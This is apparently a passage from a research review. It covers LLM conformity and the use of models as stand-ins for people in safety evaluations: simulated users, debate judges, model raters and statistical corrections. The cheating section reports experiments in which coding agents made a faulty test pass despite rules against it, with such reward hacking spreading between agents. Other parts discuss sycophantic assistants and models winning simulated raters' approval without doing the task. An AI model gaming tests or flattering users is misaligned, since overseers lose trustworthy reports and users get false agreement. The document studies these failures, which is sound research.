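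People also respond to group membership, apparently more strongly than models do. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, people conformed 58% of the time when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another, compared with a baseline of 32%. Averaged over three kinds of group label, the models' rates were 16.7% and 7.6%, compared with a baseline of 13.3%. In log-odds, which adjust for the different baselines, a majority from the model's own group had about a quarter of the effect it had on people, and a majority from another group had a little over a third.

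In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how much weight models give to other people's evidence. They gave each of nine models one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, and stated how reliable each was. A weight of 1 means following Bayes' rule exactly. When clues and advisers were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave both too little weight. When both were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers too much weight (above 1.55) and their own clue too little (0.81).

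The researchers interpret this as a shift towards social conformity under high uncertainty. But a model that counted votes and ignored their stated reliability would show part of the same pattern. Suppose each vote adds 0.35 to the log-odds. Bayes' rule calls for 0.85 at 70% reliability and 0.20 at 55%, so the model would give each vote 0.4 times the correct weight at 70% and 1.7 times the correct weight at 55%. Vote counting does not explain why advisers had about twice the weight of an equally reliable clue.

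Even irrelevant text can change a model's answers. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models after no earlier user message, a neutral one or a biased one. The neutral message strengthened the biases on average in seven of the eight models. Replacing it with a biased message usually weakened them, especially the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow what is popular. A study that compares a user's opinion only with an empty conversation may therefore attribute to the opinion an effect that any message would have had.

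Mere exposure to a statement also influences people. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants run on a version of GPT-3. Both groups rated a statement as truer if they had already rated it on another quality, such as how interesting it was. The study had a matched human sample, but it did not expose participants to a majority opinion.

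### Cheating among coding agents

Models can also influence each other's behaviour when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which AI agents (models that can use tools) wrote and tested code. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

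Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted it. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated, and 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

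The starting rate of cheating depended heavily on the instructions. Telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Among team agents with an empty record who did not get that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. This helps explain why some rates in the first row of the next table are not close to zero. That table comes from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats.

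| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the effect, whereas in Asch's experiments the effect reached full strength with a majority of three people. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's.

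Vaid suggests that agents take the label "accepted" as permission and that the code shows them a method that works. Both explanations have some support. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, though there was no cheat to copy. Agents may therefore have used the record largely as evidence of what works and what the system allows.

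This is social influence in the sense that one agent's work changes what another does. The experiments varied the record and kept the model the same, so they can show that the record caused the change. The influence also spread without any acceptance labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

But Vaid tested no people, so the 94% does not show that models exaggerate conformity. Asch's figures cannot serve as the human baseline, because his subjects gained only agreement with the group by repeating a wrong answer, while the agents gained a way to pass a test that honest code could not pass. Human programmers might also copy an accepted cheat very often.

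To find out whether language models exaggerate the human effect, researchers would have to give human programmers the same problems, rules and record, and randomly choose which of them see an accepted cheat. If seeing one raised cheating among programmers by 30 percentage points, the 90-point rise in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 4% to 94%, would be three times the human effect. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so it showed no effect.

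## Models as stand-ins for people in safety research

Vaid's experiments were about AI agents themselves, so their main findings hold without a human comparison. Much other safety research puts a model in a person's place, as the user someone might manipulate, the judge of an argument or the rater whose approval trains another model. An effect that is larger in models than in people can then make a risk look too large or too small, depending on the effect.

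### Simulated users in persuasion tests

Anthropic released Petri, a set of open-source testing tools, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model, the auditor, simulates a scenario and talks to the model under test. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic's published scores cover behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. *Inspect Petri*, a later version from Meridian Labs, comes with more than 170 short scenario descriptions. One tests for sycophancy towards a person in a manic episode, whom the auditor invents and plays over several turns.

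Tests of persuasion often simulate the listener too. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for 600 claims, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. The simulated listener's initial belief in the claim was at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how often the models tried to persuade rather than how much the listener's belief changed. They doubt that simulations can reproduce people's susceptibility, and they note that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on another. Counting attempts protects the result fairly well from exaggerated reactions, although the listener's replies still influence what the persuader writes next. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) also focused on the persuader, using 6,000 simulated conversations to study the persuasive techniques models use in everyday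 advice.

Other tests depend on the listener's reaction. In two OpenAI tests that Kowal and colleagues describe, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. If simulated targets give in more easily than people, such tests overstate the danger of a persuasive model. When researchers test a safeguard, the same error makes people look better protected than they are. For example, a warning might lower belief in a false claim by 20 points among simulated users but only 5 among real ones.

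Researchers can avoid the problem by recruiting people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model, while a control group read information cards. But it would be unethical to try to persuade volunteers to join a terrorist group, so researchers are most tempted to use simulated participants when it is hardest to check the results against real people.

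### How models and people change their minds

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether simulated people change their minds as real people do. In the study, 391 people in Britain gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They read three Reddit comments on each topic, then gave their view again on a five-point scale. Six models simulated each participant from a profile that included the person's original view.

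| Model | Average error for an individual (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 |

On average, only Llama's final views were significantly too high or too low. But the models' views changed more often than people's did, and in smaller steps. The average change was slightly larger in the models, and *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that people changed their beliefs less than models did. A persuasion test that counts everyone who changed their views at all would overstate a model's influence, while a test that counts only large changes, which matter more for a risk like radicalisation, could understate it.

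Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw each topic as a statement in favour and half as a statement against. People's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points with the favourable statement and by 0.36 with the unfavourable one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the drops were 0.54 and 0.05.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on being given people's initial opinions. When the models instead predicted those opinions from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their final views then differed significantly from people's. Removing demographics and personality from the profiles made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn that simulated debates with many rounds may drift away from human behaviour, because each round starts from the models' opinions from the previous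 one. They tested only one round, so how fast such errors grow is unknown.

### Simulated users in sycophancy tests

A test for sycophancy needs a user who disagrees, and many tests use a model for that role. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Models wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with the real one. The table shows how often users disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on their own position.

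| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 20 points |

The Claude models simulated only about 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations, so their larger differences may be due to chance. Luna's result also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the assistant had misunderstood the request. The difference from people disappears if all these replies count as pushback, but a gap of 5 to 8 points remains if only the third to half that seem to be disguised insistence count.

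Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right than real users' pushback did. When challenged, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% if it judged the position incorrect. For real users, the figures were 19% and 24%. Luna sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. An assistant that gives in to such a user is often right to do so, and it rarely faces a user who insists on a falsehood, so a test with this simulator could miss sycophancy. A simulator that disputes half of all challenges could instead exaggerate it, because the assistant gets more chances to give in than it would with real users.

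*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users in longer conversations. It asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to and rate four AI assistants, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. An automated grader scored how much users flattered and agreed with the assistant, from 1 to 10. Real users averaged 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. The assistants' replies were also slightly more sycophantic when they talked to simulated users.

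Simulated conversations also developed differently from real ones. When either a real user or the assistant was more sycophantic, the other tended to be more sycophantic in the next turn. With simulated users, the assistant became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A test with simulated users could therefore exaggerate how sycophantic ordinary conversations are, yet miss the gradual escalation that might feed a real user's delusion.

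Getting the same result from several simulators does not show that real users would produce it too. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, tested three assistants with three different simulators. Each assistant's sycophancy rate varied by 4 to 7 points across the simulators, but a second failure rate rose steeply when the simulator was a stronger model. Even the stable rates could be wrong if all three simulators differ from people in the same way. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users tend to miss the difficulties real users bring to a conversation, which can make test results too optimistic.

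### Model judges

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers, and a human judge picks one. If the method works, honest arguments should be easier to defend than dishonest ones. A weaker model can replace the human judge in experiments, but the results apply to human supervision only if people and models find the same arguments convincing.

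*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this outside debate. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The study matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts, then asked eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply had changed their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some models rejected too many arguments, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite accepted many that had not persuaded the real poster.

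The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A longer original post made people slightly harder to persuade, and this effect was more than three times as strong in the models, measured in log-odds. The effect of a longer reply was somewhat weaker in the models than in people.

In a debate experiment, a model judge that overreacts to good arguments would make debate look like a better safeguard than it is with human judges. A model judge that ignores emotional appeals would hide how well a dishonest debater might use them to persuade a person. A model judge that trusts apparent authority too much would instead make debate look less safe, because a debater who invents expert support would seem more dangerous than with human judges.

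This evidence may not carry over to debate experiments, because the forum's arguments mostly concern values and policies, while the questions in debate experiments usually have a correct answer. Each human label is also one person's decision, which other people might predict poorly too. But the eight models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so replacing one model judge with several would not remove their shared errors.

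### Model raters in training

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also train models on ratings from other models. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used logs of real conversations to train simulated users that rate the assistant after every reply. These ratings worked as well as a separate judge model's ratings when used as a training reward, and they cut the computing needed by more than half.

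Simulated users are often too generous. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. A uniform increase in reward does no harm by itself, because RLHF depends only on differences between rewards.

Exaggerated differences change the result of training. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are flattering. If human raters' preference for flattery leads training to add 1 to the log-odds of a flattering reply, the share rises to about 40%. If simulated raters' preference is twice as strong, so that training adds 2, the share rises to about 65%. The model becomes more sycophantic than human raters would have made it, and the same simulated raters would approve of it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a related danger. Some simulators agree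 with a model's mistakes, so a model in training can learn to win their approval without doing the task well.

In *PRISM-X*, however, simulated raters did not detectably exaggerate people's taste for sycophantic replies, but they did exaggerate the effect of an assistant's position. Real users ranked the first of the four assistants best 24% of the time and the last 29% of the time. Simulated users who had held their own conversations chose the first 45% of the time and the last only 7%. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise, while a fixed order would favor whichever assistant came first.

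### A pilot that promises too much

Exaggeration can also spoil a study that does recruit people. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, lists estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulated participants. For a comparison of two groups at the 5% level, the number of people per group that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

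Suppose researchers want to know whether a warning makes people harder to manipulate. A pilot with simulated participants gives d = 0.4, so they plan for about 98 people per group. If the true effect is half that size, d = 0.2, they need four times as many people, about 392 per group.

With 98 people per group, the test statistic will average 0.2 × √(98/2) = 1.4, but it has to reach 1.96 for the result to be statistically significant. The chance of that, called the study's power, is about 29%. About seven times out of ten, the researchers would fail to detect that the warning works, and they might abandon it.

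The successful studies would also be misleading because they would overstate the effect, just as small samples inflated the older dissonance literature. Only results of at least d = 0.28 would be significant, and their average would be about 0.37, which would appear to confirm the pilot.

If a pilot on a model exaggerates d by a factor of k, the study needs k² times as many people as planned. If the pilot needed the 0.56 correction from the 70 survey experiments, the sample would have to be about 3.2 times as large. Low spread in the model's answers can inflate d further, so researchers should plan with Glass's Δ instead.

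Using simulations to decide which ideas to test in people has a similar weakness. In work by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81% of main effects, but Hullman and Broska report that the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed safeguards work. A screen with both of these rates would pass about 8 of those 10 and about 75 of the other 90. About one in ten of the safeguards that passed would work, roughly the same proportion as before screening. This is a bad case, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects, but it shows why significance in a simulation is a poor filter.

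### Why rankings can survive

Ranking the safeguards may work better, because doubling every effect leaves their order unchanged. The correlation between predicted and real effects determines how often a ranking is right. If both follow bell curves, the share of pairs that a model puts in the correct order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

When simulated and human effects correlate at 0.85, as in the 70 survey experiments, a simulation correctly picks the stronger of two interventions 82% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, roughly what Hullman and Broska report for the work by Cui and colleagues, it does so 67% of the time. Mistakes are most common when the two interventions have similar effects, so a simulation is better at discarding weak ideas than at choosing between the two best.

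*PRISM-X* found that simulated users matched people's overall preferences among four assistants much better than they predicted each person's favourite. Errors about individuals largely cancelled out in the averages. The simulated users' overall preferences correlated 0.98 to 0.99 with people's, although four assistants are few for a correlation, and one version of the simulation swapped the top two, which people had rated almost equally. The simulated users identified a person's favourite only 32% to 40% of the time. Chance would give 25%, and people's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

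A ranking fails when the model exaggerates the effects of some interventions more than others. Li and Ji found that models estimated the effects of messages about social norms more accurately than the effects of exercises that ask people to imagine an experience. Suppose a written warning has a true effect of 4 points and an imagination exercise has a true effect of 6. If the model doubles the first and halves the second, it predicts 8 and 3, and researchers would choose the weaker intervention. Rankings are therefore most reliable among interventions of the same kind.

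### Human-like effects and human-like minds

Some safety researchers study the psychology of models for its own sake, not as a substitute for people's. They may make a different mistake by treating a large effect as evidence of a human-like mind, as in the claim that GPT-4o has something like a sense of self. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a model with a human-like mind has a 90% chance of showing an effect, and a model that has merely learned from text about people has an 80% chance. If the two kinds of model were equally likely beforehand, seeing the effect raises the probability of a human-like mind to only 53%.

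An effect much larger than the human one is, if anything, evidence against a shared process, because a model that worked as people do should show an effect of roughly the same size. Even a matching size would not be enough to show a shared process. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, five of the six models had no significant average error in their final views, but they did not respond to the same arguments as people. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04 to 0.02).

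Treating models as stand-ins for people is a mistake that matters for safety because people use their knowledge of other people to predict behaviour in new situations. Someone who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easy version of it. Hullman and Broska describe models that explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, which would be strange in a person. Similarly, if a model seems to show guilt in a questionnaire, that is weak evidence that it will avoid harm when it controls a computer.

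### Rescaling predictions

The simplest remedy for exaggeration is to multiply a model's predictions by a correction factor estimated from human data. This works when the new experiment resembles the ones used to estimate the factor, but it can increase the error when the experiment differs. In Spotify's analysis of headlines, GPT-4o-mini predicted an effect 39% as large as the human one. Multiplying that prediction by 0.56, a factor estimated for another model and another kind of experiment, would have reduced it to 22%. Researchers face the same mismatch whenever they borrow a correction factor.

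Li and Ji's results suggest that this problem will be common. Across their climate experiments, the errors in predicted effects varied with the type of outcome, the prompt and the country. In one of two additional datasets, differences between countries accounted for 54% of the variation in these errors. A factor estimated in the United States could therefore fail elsewhere.

Rescaling also can't correct a prediction of an effect that doesn't exist in people. If a model predicts 4 points and the true effect is zero, the corrected prediction is still 2.2. A correction factor is most useful for planning, when it is given as a range instead of a single value. For the warning study, assuming a true d between 0.2 and 0.3 gives a sample of 174 to 392 people per group, which is a better basis for a decision than 98.

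### Combining people with simulated answers

A more reliable approach is to recruit some people and use the model only to make their results more precise. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher has human answers Y from n people, the model's predictions f for the same n people, and its predictions for a much larger number N of others from the same population. The estimate of the population average is

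θ = mean(Y) − λ × [mean(f for the n people) − mean(f for the N others)]

where λ controls how much weight the predictions get. Suppose 200 people rate their trust in an AI system at 5.0 on average. The model predicts 7.2 for the same people and 7.0 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 5.0 − (7.2 − 7.0) = 4.8.

The model's overestimate of about 2 points cancels out because it affects both predictions. This leaves only the prediction that these 200 people are slightly more trusting than the population. To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher can make the same correction in each condition and subtract one result from the other. If the predictions are useless, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the human average.

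The gain depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and human answers. With a very large N and the best λ, the method reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original value. For the detailed digital twins in the study by Peng and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.20, which would reduce the variance by only 4%. Halving the number of people needed for the same precision would take a correlation of about 0.71. In an application described by Hullman and Broska, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined estimate was at best as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions.

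*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need the larger sample. Several models predict how each participant would have answered in either condition, and the method gives more weight to the predictions that reduce uncertainty most. It always includes an estimate based on human data alone, so in large samples it is never less precise than that estimate. In tests on existing experiments, cut down to 75 participants each, the method reduced the number of participants needed by up to 20%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives related estimates of treatment effects that remain unbiased even in small samples.

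These designs randomly assign real people, which purely simulated experiments do not. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment can be confounded, as an observational study can. For example, a prompt that mentions a high price may also lead the model to simulate a richer customer, so the two price conditions no longer contain the same kind of customer.

Combined designs still need human participants, which is their main drawback for safety research. So researchers can use them to study a warning label or a sycophantic assistant, but not to measure how well a model recruits terrorists. Researchers also have to draw the human sample from the population they care about. Data from a few hundred students would correct the model's errors about students, but might not correct its errors about vulnerable users.

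### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, can make it better at simulating people. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The researchers built it and used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B. In studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than the original model's and 15% better than GPT-4o's.

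When the researchers trained on some conditions of a study and tested on the others, the improvement was 71%. Human data from the same experiment therefore seems to help more than data from other experiments. But both figures concern the distribution of answers, and Li and Ji found that more realistic answers can come with less accurate effects. A simulator for safety research should therefore also pass a test of how well it predicts differences between conditions in experiments it was not trained on.

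Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, has had broader tests. According to Hullman and Broska, its developers checked its predictions for new participants and new experiments, and examined how well its internal activations predicted human brain scans. The developers concluded that it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. Centaur's poorer results on the reworded moral scenarios are evidence against such a general claim. Its lack of omission bias is more encouraging, but it could still be inaccurate in other ways.

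### Validation on one task as a licence for another

Claims like the one about Centaur rest on a common line of reasoning that if a model gives human-like results on one task, researchers can use it on a related task without collecting human data. Hullman and Broska argue that this reasoning cannot support firm conclusions, partly because the model may have seen the first task in training but not the second. Of 53 comparisons between models and people in a review they cite, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues tested predictions on new material.

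Second, small errors can bias a result if they differ between the groups a researcher compares. Suppose a model overestimates one party's charitable donations by $5 and underestimates the other's by $5. Its average error is zero, but the difference between the parties is off by $10. In a simulation that Hullman and Broska cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimated effect by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

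Defenders of simulation can reply that all science involves generalising from tested cases to untested ones. Luke Hewitt accepts part of the criticism. According to Miller, Hewitt thinks users should ask whether their case is close enough to validated ones, and that the answer is usually not yet clear. Hewitt would still simulate an experiment on climate attitudes before running it, because a wrong prediction does less harm when it is used only to choose the wording or the conditions.

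Researchers can also generalise soundly by defining the full set of cases in advance, drawing a random sample and collecting human answers for it. For example, combining 20 false claims, 5 persuading models and 3 kinds of listener gives 300 cases. If people take part in a random 60 of them, the stand-in model's accuracy on those 60 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 300, with a known margin of error. The estimate does not extend to a new persuading model or a different kind of listener.

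A simulation's accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of person being simulated. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with real ones in a test of a customer-service agent. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over levels of difficulty, was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Validating the simulator only on the first group would have missed the larger gap for the second.
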